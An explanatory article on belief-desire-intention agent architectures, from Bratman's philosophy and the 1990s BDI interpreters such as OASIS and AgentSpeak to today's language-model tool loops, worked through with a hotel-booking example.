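# Control cycles for language-model agents with beliefs, goals and intentions

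## Beliefs, desires, intentions and the cycle that joins them

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model is a design for software agents, which are programs that take in information, decide what to do and act. A BDI agent keeps three kinds of record: beliefs about how the world is, desires about how it would like the world to be, and intentions about what it has settled on doing. The agent repeats a control cycle in which it perceives, updates its beliefs, chooses a goal, commits to a plan and carries out a step of that plan.

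The idea came from Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University who developed a theory of human planning in the 1980s. Computer scientists almost immediately began using it to design programs. *BDI Agent Architectures* (De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) surveys the thirty years of agent languages and platforms that followed. In most of those systems, the beliefs were logical formulas and programmers wrote the plans by hand. Developers now also build the cycle out of requests to language models. These models can interpret a message in plain English and generate a plan that no programmer foresaw, but they retain no information from one request to the next.

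### A hotel booking, once round the cycle

*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes an assistant that is looking for a hotel. It has searched, then filtered the results by location and then by rating, when the user sends a new message. To extend the example, suppose the user wants two nights in the city centre at a hotel guests rate at least 4 out of 5, and expects the assistant to book it.

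The request reaches the assistant as a *percept*, which is anything that arrives during a cycle, such as a message, a sensor reading or a tool result. The assistant uses percepts to form *beliefs*, the statements it currently uses as information about the world. One belief is that the user wants two nights in the centre. The search adds many more, such as that a certain hotel has one room left at 140 euros. Beliefs can be false. If another guest takes that room a minute later, the assistant's belief will stay wrong until a new percept corrects it.

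A *desire* is a state of affairs that the agent would like to bring about. The assistant has several on the user's behalf, such as a low price, a central street and a good rating. These may conflict, since hotels on central streets tend to be expensive. A *goal* is a desire that the agent has chosen to pursue, and its goals should be compatible with one another. Here the goal is a two-night reservation at a central hotel with a rating of 4 or more, and the assistant uses price only to choose between hotels that qualify. BDI researchers call this selection of goals *deliberation*. A separate step, *means-ends reasoning*, produces a *plan* for reaching the goal. Here the plan is to search for hotels, filter them by location and then by rating, and book the cheapest one left. The assistant may know many other plans for finding a hotel, but once it commits to this one, the goal and plan together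 form an *intention*.

Then the agent acts, usually by taking one step. It runs the search, receives the list of hotels as a new percept, and starts the cycle again.

After both filters have run, the user writes, "I'd rather be near the airport." This percept changes the assistant's belief about what the user wants, and with it the goal. The search is still valid because it covered the whole city, but the location filter used what is now the wrong district. The rating filter used the location filter's list, so its output is also out of date, although the user never mentioned ratings. The assistant therefore keeps the search, commits to a plan that redoes both filters, and takes the next step. If the user had instead asked it to check the reviews as well, all three finished steps would have remained valid.

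An agent can go wrong even in forming a belief from a percept. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark that changes web agents' instructions partway through a task, includes a request in which the user first asks for the top-rated hotel in Manhattan and then switches to "5-star reviews". The benchmark marks that wording "fail" because it could mean an average score of 5.0 or at least one five-star review, and those criteria pick out different hotels. Both also differ from a hotel's official star class. An agent that adopts one reading without saying so then believes the user has a preference that the user never expressed.

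A belief is any record the program uses as information when it makes a choice, such as a row in a database or a sentence in a prompt. An intention is any record that keeps the program on a course of action and shapes its later choices. These terms do not imply that the program has an inner life, and the engineering does not depend on whether it experiences anything.

### Why intentions are more than beliefs plus desires

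An agent that records beliefs and desires may not seem to need a separate record of intentions. Someone who raises an arm to hail a cab wants a cab and believes that raising an arm will get one. A long tradition in philosophy held that the intention consists only of this desire, this belief, and the right connection between them and the movement. Bratman nicknames this a "glue theory" in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992).

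The theory fits raising an arm better than it fits intending to take next Sunday's flight. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) started from intentions about the future and treated them as parts of larger, unfinished plans. On this account, an agent can want something most without being committed to it. The assistant may rank one hotel first but still be comparing it with others, and have arranged nothing else around that choice. The difference is clearer when options are tied. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) points out that people often settle on one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. If two equally good hotels cost the same, nothing the assistant believes or wants favours either. Once it picks one, though, there is a definite answer to which airport bus it should recommend, so settling has added something that the earlier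 beliefs and desires did not contain.

An intention shapes later reasoning, as in Bratman's example of a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Because he intends to fly, Bratman has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He can put this off, but he must settle it before it is too late to leave. The intention also combines with his others to rule out options. He plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he excludes an afternoon limousine before weighing any options. That leaves a cab and a bus, which he can compare on speed, convenience and cost. Finally, the intention persists, so he does not reconsider every hour whether to fly on Sunday.

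Bratman gives two reasons for an agent to commit to plans instead of doing whatever looks best at each moment. The first is that people "are not frictionless deliberators", because thinking takes time and gets in the way of other things, so it helps to do some of it in advance. The second is that commitments help people coordinate. For example, Bratman's spouse can plan to be at the airport on Sunday because the flight is settled.

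Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this into a specification for a machine. The world keeps changing while an agent computes, so the assumptions behind a calculation may become false before it finishes. In their design, a means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill gaps in plans the agent has already adopted, and an "opportunity analyzer" proposes responses to changes in the surroundings. A compatibility filter then checks every option and blocks those that conflict with existing plans. The agent deliberates over the remaining options and forms new intentions.

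The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, or it saves nothing. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it might check only whether two actions overlap in time and place, and they accept that a quick filter will make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets conflicting options through, and a "clogged" one blocks harmless options.

A filter with no exceptions would make the agent too stubborn, so a second mechanism, the filter override, lists conditions under which the agent still considers an option that conflicts with its plan. The agent is cautious if it then reopens the plan and bold if it keeps to it. The paper illustrates this with Rosie, a robot that sets out to repair a computer display and brings a replacement picture tube. On arrival, Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering is well worth it here, since turning a knob costs far less than a new tube.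 In another version, the old tube can be repaired. Rosie weighs repair against replacement and concludes that repair is slightly better, but the deliberation takes more time than repair saves.

Reconsidering a plan is worthwhile only when the gain from changing course exceeds the effort of deliberating, but the agent generally cannot know the gain until it has deliberated. Bratman and colleagues note that if an agent reconsidered its plans only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, it could skip the deliberation and switch immediately. Real designs that reduce pointless reconsideration also miss more worthwhile changes, so designers have to balance the two errors.

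Philosophers still argue about whether it is rational for an agent to keep a plan it would reject on reconsideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) presents a dilemma. If the general usefulness of sticking to plans counts in favour of today's action, deciding to do something foolish can give the agent a reason to do it. If it does not count, an agent that sticks to its plan is acting irrationally today just because doing so usually works out. Some philosophers conclude that intentions are not subject to demands of consistency and coherence. Others think an intention is a kind of belief about what one is going to do.

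The dilemma is less serious for a software designer, who can judge a habit of reconsideration by its results over many tasks, whatever happens in individual cases. In 1992, Bratman conjectured that this purely results-based standard might suit the design of an artificial planner better than it suits people.

### What the model does and what the code around it does

A language-model call is one request to a model, which takes in text, and in many cases images, and returns text. The model retains nothing from the call. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the company's standard interface as "stateless", which means that the developer's program sends the whole conversation with every call. In the hotel example, the first call contains the instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns a search request as text, and ordinary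 code runs the search. The second call contains everything in the first, plus the model's reply and the list of hotels. By the time the user mentions the airport, the program has sent the original request four or five times.

Providers can store the transcript for the developer. OpenAI lets a developer refer to an earlier response instead of resending it, and Anthropic is testing a similar feature in which a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. The model still has to receive the earlier text to use it, and OpenAI still bills for those earlier tokens (the word fragments that models process) as input.

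This matters for Bratman's account because persistence is a large part of what makes something an intention. The model can choose a plan within a single call, but the plan survives to the next call only if something stores it and includes it in the input. The stored version may also be unfaithful, because Anthropic's interface accepts earlier replies attributed to the model that it never wrote. A program could insert a commitment to a hotel near the airport, and the next call would receive it as part of the history.

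The *context window*, the amount of text a model can handle in one call, limits how much can be resent. OpenAI counts the input, the output and any intermediate reasoning towards it. Long inputs cause problems even below the limit. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, an effect known as context rot. Someone therefore has to decide what goes into each call, and a designer who keeps the user's constraints in a short list may get better results than one who sends two hundred hotel descriptions.

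That selection is part of the job of the *harness*, the ordinary program code around a model that builds the input, runs the tools and determines when to stop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the term in nearly this way, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) uses it for the core loop and execution logic of the company's coding agent. The model can only request an action, such as booking a room, by producing text. The harness then carries out the request or rejects it.

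An agent's report of what it did can differ from what happened. In a post on testing agents, Anthropic distinguishes an agent's closing message, "Your flight has been booked", from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent that believes the flight is booked only because it said so has no evidence for that belief. It could get evidence with one line of code that looks up the reservation.

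At each stage of the cycle, a designer can have the model do the work, have code do it, or have one propose and the other check. The choices for the hotel assistant might look like this, where a belief base is an explicit store of beliefs that code can read and change, and a plan library is a stored set of plans with the conditions under which each applies.

| Stage | Model does it | Code does it | One proposes, the other checks |
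|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Reads the user's message as written | Reads a form with fixed fields | Model extracts the dates; code rejects dates in the past |
| Update beliefs | Relies on the conversation so far | Writes each tool result into a belief base | Model proposes a new belief; code tests it against the old ones |
| Choose a goal | Judges what the user cares about most | Applies a fixed order of priority | Model suggests goals; code refuses any that clash |
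| Commit to a plan | Writes the steps afresh | Takes a plan from the library | Model picks from the library; code confirms that the plan applies |
| Act | Chooses each tool request | Runs the next step of the plan | Model requests the booking; code verifies the price, then the reservation |

The model's advantage is that it can handle requests nobody has written a rule for, such as "somewhere my mother would like". Code does the same thing every time, and a programmer can inspect it. How to divide the work between them is partly an empirical question, and Chowdhury's experiments suggest that the division can matter a good deal. When the user changed the request, a model that had to judge each finished step separately was unreliable. The same model did far better when it only had to classify the change once and code worked out which steps it affected. In a synthetic test, this second arrangement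 matched the best achievable result with all three models Chowdhury tried (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). These models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, and the changes of mind came from templates and paraphrases instead of real users, so how much a newer model would gain from the same help remains open.

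## The BDI interpreter of 1995 and its air-traffic agents

In the BDI systems of the 1990s, ordinary code handled every stage of the control cycle. The best-known outline of that code is about ten lines of pseudocode by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne. It describes a BDI interpreter, a program that runs the cycle over explicit stores of beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff published the pseudocode in *BDI Agents* in 1995, along with an argument for keeping those stores, a logic for reasoning about them, and an account of OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport.

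### Why the program stores its intentions

At Sydney airport, a controller called the Flow Director decides the order in which arriving aircraft land, gives each a landing time, and asks pilots to change speed, fly a longer or shorter path, or circle. Rao and Georgeff use a program for this job as their example. The wind shifts unpredictably, and the program gets wind readings only from some aircraft, at some times and places. Its objectives can conflict, since landing one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 may be incompatible with maximizing runway use.

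No single reading covers the whole sky, so the program has to store earlier readings and revise them as its beliefs. It also needs a record of its objectives and how much each one matters, which are its desires. With these, it could recalculate the best action whenever anything changed, as classical decision theory prescribes, but this is too slow for the reason Bratman and colleagues had given: the wind may shift again before the calculation finishes. Conventional software runs each procedure to the end without checking whether it is still worthwhile, and the longer it runs, the more likely it is that some change has made it pointless. Rao and Georgeff's program instead stores the result of its last decision as an intention, acts on it, and reconsiders it only after a significant change.

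This works only if the program can recognise a significant change instantly, which they state as an assumption. If checking whether a wind shift matters took as long as recomputing the landing order, storing the order would save no time. Bratman and colleagues' compatibility filter had to run quickly for the same reason. Air traffic suits the assumption fairly well, because comparing one aircraft's predicted arrival with its assigned time takes far less work than searching through possible landing orders. Experiments are needed to determine how often an agent should reconsider its plans, and Georgeff and David Kinny had begun running them by 1991.

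### One pass through the loop

The interpreter stores beliefs, desires and intentions in three data structures and keeps events in a queue. Events can be external, such as a radar report, or internal, such as a new subgoal. After setting up its initial state, the interpreter repeats a cycle of seven calls. The right-hand column gives examples of how these calls might apply to landing aircraft.

| Call | What it does | Example |
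|---|---|---|
| `option-generator` | Reads the event queue and lists what the agent could do | A new aircraft is on radar; the agent could add it to the end of the order or compute a new order |
| `deliberate` | Selects some of the options | It selects a new order |
| `update-intentions` | Adds the selected options to the intentions | It records the new order as its commitment |
| `execute` | Performs an atomic action, if an intention calls for one now | It sends an aircraft its landing time |
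| `get-new-external-events` | Adds anything that happened outside during this pass to the queue | A wind report has arrived |
| `drop-successful-attitudes` | Removes desires and intentions that the agent has achieved | It removes the order once every aircraft has landed |
| `drop-impossible-attitudes` | Removes desires that cannot come true and intentions that the agent cannot carry out | It removes the order if the next aircraft cannot make its time |

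An *atomic* action is one that the agent cannot interrupt. Because the agent collects new events after acting, the option generator doesn't read the wind report in the example until the next pass. But the agent checks the queue after each step instead of running a whole plan first.

The loop has no separate line for updating beliefs. De Silva and colleagues give a shorter modern version in which the agent collects events, updates its beliefs, selects plans and executes one step of an intention. Their version has no separate lines for dropping goals, and languages differ in how they drop them.

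Rao and Georgeff say that their loop is an idealisation and not a practical system. It assumes that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions are logically closed, meaning that each set already contains everything that follows from its members. The procedures needed to establish what follows are, in their words, "not computable". No program can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it follows from a given set of others. Even when a proof exists, there is no limit on how long finding it can take, and an air-traffic system must respond in limited time. They also admit that they have not shown how to make option generation and deliberation fast enough for real-time use.

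### The simplifications in PRS and dMARS

The working version came from the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), one of the first BDI systems built, and its successor, dMARS. They use the same loop but store much simpler information in its data structures.

The program stores beliefs as plain facts about the present. An example from *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) is `(position CAW -33.945 151.172)`, which records the latitude and longitude of an aircraft called CAW. The program cannot store "either CAW or QF24 will be late" or "if the wind turns, CAW will be late". This restriction lets it check a belief by looking it up instead of proving it.

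The plan library holds the agent's knowledge of how to do things. Each plan has a trigger, which is the event that makes it relevant, and a precondition, which must hold before the agent can use it. The body of the plan lists actions and subgoals. In OASIS, the trigger for the plan "Verify Aircraft Progress" is an aircraft's arrival at a checkpoint. The precondition is that the agent has an estimated arrival time for that checkpoint and a limit on the acceptable error. The body subtracts the estimated time from the actual one. If the difference is within the limit, the plan ends; otherwise, the agent takes on the subgoal of constructing a new plan for the aircraft.

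As printed, this plan catches only late aircraft. One that arrives five minutes early has a difference of minus five, which is below any positive limit. The interpreter would run the plan correctly and still miss the early aircraft, because the quality of each plan depends on whoever wrote it.

The interpreter represents each intention as a stack of plans, much like the stack a program uses to track subroutines. If a plan to land an aircraft at 01:03 reaches the subgoal of slowing it down, the interpreter finds a plan for slowing down and puts it on top of the stack. When that plan finishes, the landing plan resumes. An agent can have several stacks and suspend some while it works on others.

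The interpreter chooses the plan for a subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal, so it can use the latest beliefs, but it may also start on a course of action that it cannot complete. Sardina and Padgham (2007) explain in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* that designers of BDI systems assumed late choices, together with retrying after failure, would eventually succeed wherever success was possible. This assumption is reasonable when the agent can undo a bad start, but not when an early step uses up something that a later step needs.

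The main advantage Rao and Georgeff report is that the agents are easy to change. Programmers can add a plan for an unusual situation without editing the existing ones. When developers of an air-combat simulator replaced FORTRAN rules for pilots' reasoning with plans, the time needed to change tactics fell from two months to less than a day. This evidence comes from the people who built the technology and concerns how fast programmers can work, not how well the agents decide.

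### Rules for giving up

In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, made the conditions for dropping a goal part of a formal theory of intention. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it wants *p* to be true later, believes that *p* is not true now, and will keep the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true:

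`PGOAL(p) = GOAL(later p) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ [(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(never p)) before ¬GOAL(later p)]`

The hotel assistant has such a goal if it believes it has no reservation and will keep trying until it believes either that it has one or that it can never get one. Cohen and Levesque call this commitment fanatical. They also define a relativised kind, in which the agent can drop the goal when some other stated condition holds, such as the user no longer wanting a room.

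In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treat intention as a basic attitude instead of defining it through goals and beliefs. This lets them state the rule for dropping intentions separately and vary it. They model the future as a tree whose branches are the choices open to the agent. Something is *optional* if it holds on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it holds on all of them. They then define three commitment strategies for an intention to bring about φ (phi, a stand-in for any statement). In the table, φ is "the user has a room in the centre".

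| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | Every central hotel is full | The user cancels the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | `BEL(φ)` | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
| Single-minded | `BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional(eventually φ))` | Stops | Keeps trying, since a room is still possible |
| Open-minded | `BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional(eventually φ))` | Stops | Stops |

A blindly committed agent stops only when it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also stops when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent stops when success is no longer its goal. Like the single-minded agent, it gives up on hotels it believes are full, because in this logic an agent cannot keep a goal it believes is unachievable.

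Designers can mix the strategies. Rao and Georgeff suggest an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means, so that it can change its goals but does not keep reconsidering how to achieve them. They do not claim that any one strategy suits every application. But pure single-mindedness seems a bad choice for an assistant working on someone's behalf, because the assistant would still book a room after the trip was cancelled.

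### What the agent may hold at one moment

Commitment strategies govern how intentions change over time. BDI logic also has static constraints, which apply at each moment. An agent's beliefs must be consistent, so it cannot believe both a statement and its opposite:

`BEL(φ) → ¬BEL(¬φ)`

The same holds for intentions. An agent cannot intend to have a room tonight and also intend not to have one:

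`INTEND(φ) → ¬INTEND(¬φ)`

Finally, an agent cannot intend what it believes to be impossible. In the 1991 logic, an agent that intends to keep open a future containing φ must have that as a goal, and an agent with that goal must believe that such a future exists. Together these give:

`INTEND(optional(eventually φ)) → BEL(optional(eventually φ))`

The agent must believe that at least one branch leads to success, but not that it will succeed. By 1995 Rao and Georgeff presented this requirement as one option among several. A weaker version requires only that the agent not believe failure is inevitable, so it can hold intentions without a firm opinion about whether they can succeed. They describe twelve possible systems and leave the choice to the designer, because they doubt that a single set of axioms fits every useful agent.

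Rao and Georgeff's logic also does not require an agent to intend everything it believes will follow from its intended actions. Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may believe that pain always comes with it, without intending the pain. An agent that did intend the pain would have a reason to look for another source of it if the dentist's anaesthetic worked. Rao and Georgeff let the agent use its belief about pain, for instance to decide to bring a painkiller, without adopting pain as a goal. They argue that Cohen and Levesque's theory avoids the problem only when the agent may at some point stop believing that the pain will follow.

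Agents in the logic believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, which the logic's designers acknowledge is unrealistic. This is one reason a real program can only approximate them. Programs that keep a short list of facts avoid this problem but lose the automatic guarantee of consistency. A belief base can contain both `full(astoria)` and `available(astoria)` unless a programmer has specified that the two conflict.

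### How OASIS kept to its schedule

OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling) assigned one agent to each arriving aircraft and had five others for the airport as a whole, including a wind model and a *sequencer* that set the landing order. By 1995, as many as seventy or eighty agents ran at once. Sydney could land 60 aircraft an hour in good weather with two intersecting runways, but other runway combinations could cut that to 12, so a good landing order was important.

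Ljungberg and Lucas work through a case with three aircraft, S1, N and S2, which would reach a single runway at 01:01, 01:02 and 01:03 if left alone. They must land at least three minutes apart. The sequencer brings S1 forward to 01:00 and assigns 01:03 to N and 01:06 to S2, for a total delay of four minutes. Leaving S1 at 01:01 would push the others to 01:04 and 01:07 and raise the total delay to six minutes. Each aircraft's agent then works out how to meet its assigned time. The agent for N offers the Flow Director a choice between a path 7.5 nautical miles longer and a descent at 280 knots instead of 300.

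Suppose the Flow Director chooses the slower descent and N then passes a radio beacon a minute late. N's agent cancels the slowdown, and N returns to 300 knots. It still lands at 01:03, so the sequencer does not have to reconsider anything. N's agent would have requested a new landing time only if N had been too late to meet that one, and S2 would then have needed a new time too.

Rao and Georgeff describe the sequencer as single-minded. It keeps its schedule until it believes that all the aircraft have landed in the planned order, or until it no longer believes that the next one can meet its assigned time. Under classical decision theory, a change in the wind should make it recalculate the whole sequence even if every aircraft could still land on time. The committed sequencer avoids that recalculation, but it can miss a better order that the new wind has made possible.

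Stability also helps the people involved. Flow Directors do not normally ask a pilot to slow down after asking the same pilot to speed up, and the planning part of each aircraft agent had to follow this practice. An agent that recalculated after every gust could easily produce such reversals. Bratman likewise argued that stable intentions help people coordinate with one another.

Single-mindedness probably does not describe everything the prototype did. According to a project description, *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, the design also responded to changes in what controllers wanted, such as when an aircraft had an emergency. An emergency can call for a new sequence even when every assigned time is still achievable. An open-minded agent, unlike a strictly single-minded one, would treat that as a reason to drop the schedule.

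OASIS only advised the Flow Director, who chose among its suggestions and could overrule them. The prototype ran alongside the controllers on live radar data and completed its operational tests in April 1995. The institute planned a commercial version, HORIZON, for 1997. The published accounts do not include how much delay OASIS saved or a comparison of its sequencer with one that recalculated constantly. The trials are therefore evidence that a BDI system could work with real traffic, but they do not establish that commitment gave better landing orders.

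### A hotel plan in AgentSpeak(L)

By the mid-1990s the logic and the programs had drifted apart. The logic treated belief, desire and intention as operators in formulas, while systems such as PRS treated them as data structures. Rao (1996) tried to close the gap from the programming side with AgentSpeak(L), a small language that abstracts the main features of PRS and gives them precise rules of execution. Jason is a widely used interpreter for an extended version of it. In that notation, a booking plan for the hotel assistant could look like this:

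```
+!room_booked(Area, Nights)
    : cheapest(Hotel, Area) & not full(Hotel)
    <- !price_checked(Hotel);
       reserve(Hotel, Nights);
       ?reservation(Hotel, Code).
```

The first line is the trigger, and `+!` means the agent has acquired a new goal. The condition after the colon must hold when the agent selects the plan. The steps after the arrow are a subgoal (marked `!`), an action, and a test of the agent's beliefs (marked `?`). Words with capital letters are variables.

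Suppose the assistant has already searched and filtered, and believes `cheapest(astoria, centre)`. At the start of a cycle, Jason takes in percepts and messages and updates the belief base. It then selects one event, here the new goal `room_booked(centre, 2)`, and looks for plans with a matching trigger. The match sets `Area` to `centre` and `Nights` to 2. Next, Jason checks the plan's condition against the belief base, which sets `Hotel` to `astoria`. The test `not full(astoria)` succeeds because the belief base contains no record that the Astoria is full, so it would succeed even if the assistant had never checked for vacancies.

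Jason now makes the plan the base of a new intention and executes one step, which posts `price_checked(astoria)` as a subgoal. In the next cycle, it selects the subgoal's event, finds a plan for checking prices and puts that plan on top of the intention's stack. The price plan queries the hotel's website. The answer arrives as a percept in a later cycle, the price plan finishes, and the booking plan continues with `reserve(astoria, 2)`. The website's confirmation becomes a belief, which satisfies the final test and completes the intention.

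If the test finds no reservation, Jason can look for a plan to find out whether one exists, such as one that asks the website again. If the booking plan fails, Jason suspends the intention and posts the event `-!room_booked(centre, 2)`. A programmer can write another plan, triggered by that event, to clean up and perhaps post the goal again.

Suppose the airport message from the earlier example arrives during the price check. The assistant now believes that the user wants to be near the airport, but Jason checked the plan's condition when it selected the plan and does not check it again. Unless the programmer has provided for this case, the assistant goes on to book the Astoria in the centre. De Silva and colleagues trace such behaviour to Jason's use of *procedural* goals, which commit the agent to doing something and which a change of belief does not by itself remove. A *declarative* goal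 describes a state of the world, and the agent drops it once it believes that the state holds. Jason programmers can imitate declarative goals with extra plans, such as one that responds to the new preference by dropping the old goal and posting a new one.

A programmer who uses a BDI language does not automatically get the commitment described in the theory. Sardina and Padgham point out that AgentSpeak lets an agent drop a whole intention as soon as it cannot take the next step, even if the obstacle is temporary. In their example, an agent wants to quench its thirst and goes to a shop for a can of soda. The soda is sold out, but the shop has water. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on drinking altogether. An agent in CANPLAN, an earlier language on which Sardina had worked, may wait indefinitely for more soda. Both responses are foolish because the agent wanted soda only to quench its thirst.

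Sardina and Padgham's language, CANPLAN2, lets the agent abandon the soda and buy the water. Programmers can give each goal a success condition and a failure condition, and at the end of every cycle the agent drops any such goal if it believes either condition holds. Sardina and Padgham prove that an agent that starts without already achieved or impossible goals of this kind never carries one past the end of a cycle. This guarantee improves on AgentSpeak, but "impossible" here means only that the failure condition written by the programmer is met. If that condition doesn't include "the shop has closed for good", the agent will not drop the goal for that reason.

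### Believing in success and achieving it

The last two lines of the 1995 loop make an ideal agent check its commitments on every pass and drop those it has achieved or cannot achieve. But the agent judges this by its own beliefs, which can be wrong. A sequencer will discard a good schedule if it wrongly believes that the next aircraft is too late, or keep a failed schedule if it wrongly believes that the aircraft is on time.

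The formal results have the same limit. Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually *believe* it has achieved what it intends. This is because such an agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, and a separate axiom, meant to prevent endless procrastination, requires every intention to end at some point. Rao and Georgeff note that the result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, and they consider it less useful than they would like.

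Rao and Georgeff add the axiom `BEL(φ) → φ`, which makes everything the agent believes true, so that an agent that believes it has achieved its goal has in fact achieved it. They concede that real agents would find this hard to satisfy because it covers beliefs about the future. They also prove, under a more practical condition, that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it performs only intended actions and does not lose the relevant beliefs along the way. They think it reasonable to expect this "in a world free of surprises", though most airports are not free of surprises. In their 1995 paper they add that designers can verify some behaviours by model checking, which also requires a description of how the environment changes.

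OASIS dealt with false beliefs through engineering. Each aircraft agent compared the predicted and actual times at which its aircraft passed successive points. If an aircraft was late, radar could show whether it had left its planned path or altitude. Radar could not distinguish a pilot flying at the wrong air speed from an error in the wind estimate, because both have the same effect on one aircraft. The agents therefore sent their observations to the wind model, which compared several aircraft in the same area and corrected the estimate for all of them.

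The hotel plan needs a similar safeguard at its final step, because a plan can also write to the belief base. If the plan recorded a reservation when it sent the request, `?reservation(Hotel, Code)` would succeed without outside confirmation. Jason can label each belief with its source, so the plan can use `?reservation(Hotel, Code)[source(percept)]` to require a confirmation from outside the agent.

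## The plain tool loop, where the transcript holds everything

Most language-model agents in use today keep one record, the transcript, which contains the instructions, the user's messages, everything the model has written and every tool result so far. They have no belief base, plan library or stack of intentions. The harness sends the transcript to the model, which writes some reasoning and usually a tool call, such as a hotel search. The harness runs the tool, appends the result and sends the longer transcript back. The loop ends when the model's reply contains no tool call.

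```
transcript = [instructions, tool descriptions, user's request]

repeat
    reply = model(transcript)
    append reply to transcript
    if reply contains no tool request
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool request in reply
        result = run the tool, or refuse to
        append result to transcript
```

In this loop, one model call replaces the first three calls in Rao and Georgeff's interpreter, which generated options, deliberated and updated the intentions. The loop has no counterpart to their last two calls, which dropped goals the agent had achieved or could not achieve. The form of the model's reply determines when the loop stops, regardless of the state of the world. In its account of the coding agent Codex, OpenAI gives "I added the architecture.md you asked for" as an example of a message that ends a turn. In a loop like this one, that message would end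 the turn even if the file did not exist.

### ReAct and the idea of a thought

The loop took its present form when Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let a model mix written reasoning with actions. They start from an agent that has, at step *t*, a context containing everything it has observed and done:

`c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)`

Each *o* is an observation, and each *a* is an action from a set *A*, such as searching Wikipedia. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* contains every possible piece of text. An action from *L* is a *thought*. It does nothing to the outside world and brings back no observation, so its only effect is to lengthen the context:

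`c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought)`

A plan is one kind of thought. If the model writes that it will search, then filter, then book, later calls will include that sentence in their input, which is the only way the plan affects what the agent does.

For their main results, Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B without further training and put one to six worked examples in its prompt. ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and 10 points higher on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The gains were smaller on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The model answered 27.4% of these questions correctly with thoughts and actions, 25.7% with actions alone and 29.4% with thoughts alone.

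The ReAct paper also reports a manual review of 200 HotpotQA runs. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and none when it could also search, as in ReAct. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone. In one frequent pattern, the model got stuck repeating an earlier thought and action. In AgentSpeak, a failed step produces a failure event that can trigger another plan. The plain loop only adds the failure to the transcript, and the model may try the same thing again.

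*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the early gains on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems. In its experiments, replacing words with synonyms could disrupt performance. These findings are a good reason not to credit the 2022 scores to interleaved reasoning. They matter less for current agents, because developers now train models to call tools and no longer need to demonstrate the format with near-copies of the task.

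### The hotel booking as a transcript

The hotel assistant from the first section could run on this loop. The table lists what its transcript might contain by the time the user has mentioned the airport.

| Item | Added by | Content | Nearest BDI term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Asks for two nights in the centre, rated 4 or more | Percept, and the source of the goal |
| 2 | Model | Plans to search, filter by location and rating, and book the cheapest; requests the search | Intention and first action |
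| 3 | Harness | 200 hotels | Percept and beliefs |
| 4 | Model | Requests the location filter for the centre | Action |
| 5 | Harness | 60 central hotels | Percept and beliefs |
| 6 | Model | Requests the rating filter | Action |
| 7 | Harness | 22 hotels, of which the Astoria is cheapest | Percept and beliefs |
| 8 | User | Would rather be near the airport | Percept, and a change of goal |
| 9 | Model | Reasons that both filters are out of date; requests the location filter for the airport | Revised intention and action |

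The transcript contains the beliefs, goal and intention, but only as text. Item 8 does not delete item 1, and the list of central hotels is still in the transcript when the model writes item 9. Nothing in the code would prevent the model from writing a request to book the Astoria as item 9.

The AgentSpeak version had the opposite weakness, because it would have gone on to book the Astoria unless a programmer had written a rule for a change of district. The plain loop needs no such rule, since the airport message is in the input to the next call and the model can change its plan at once. In the terms of Bratman, Israel and Pollack, this agent has no filter protecting its plans, so the model can reconsider everything at each call.

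Leaving outdated text in place also saves money. If the working directory changes during a conversation, Codex appends a message giving the new one and leaves the old message alone. OpenAI can reuse earlier computation only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last. With that reuse, the cost of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than to its square. A BDI program would replace the old directory in its stored beliefs, whereas Codex sends the model both directories and relies on it to use the later one.

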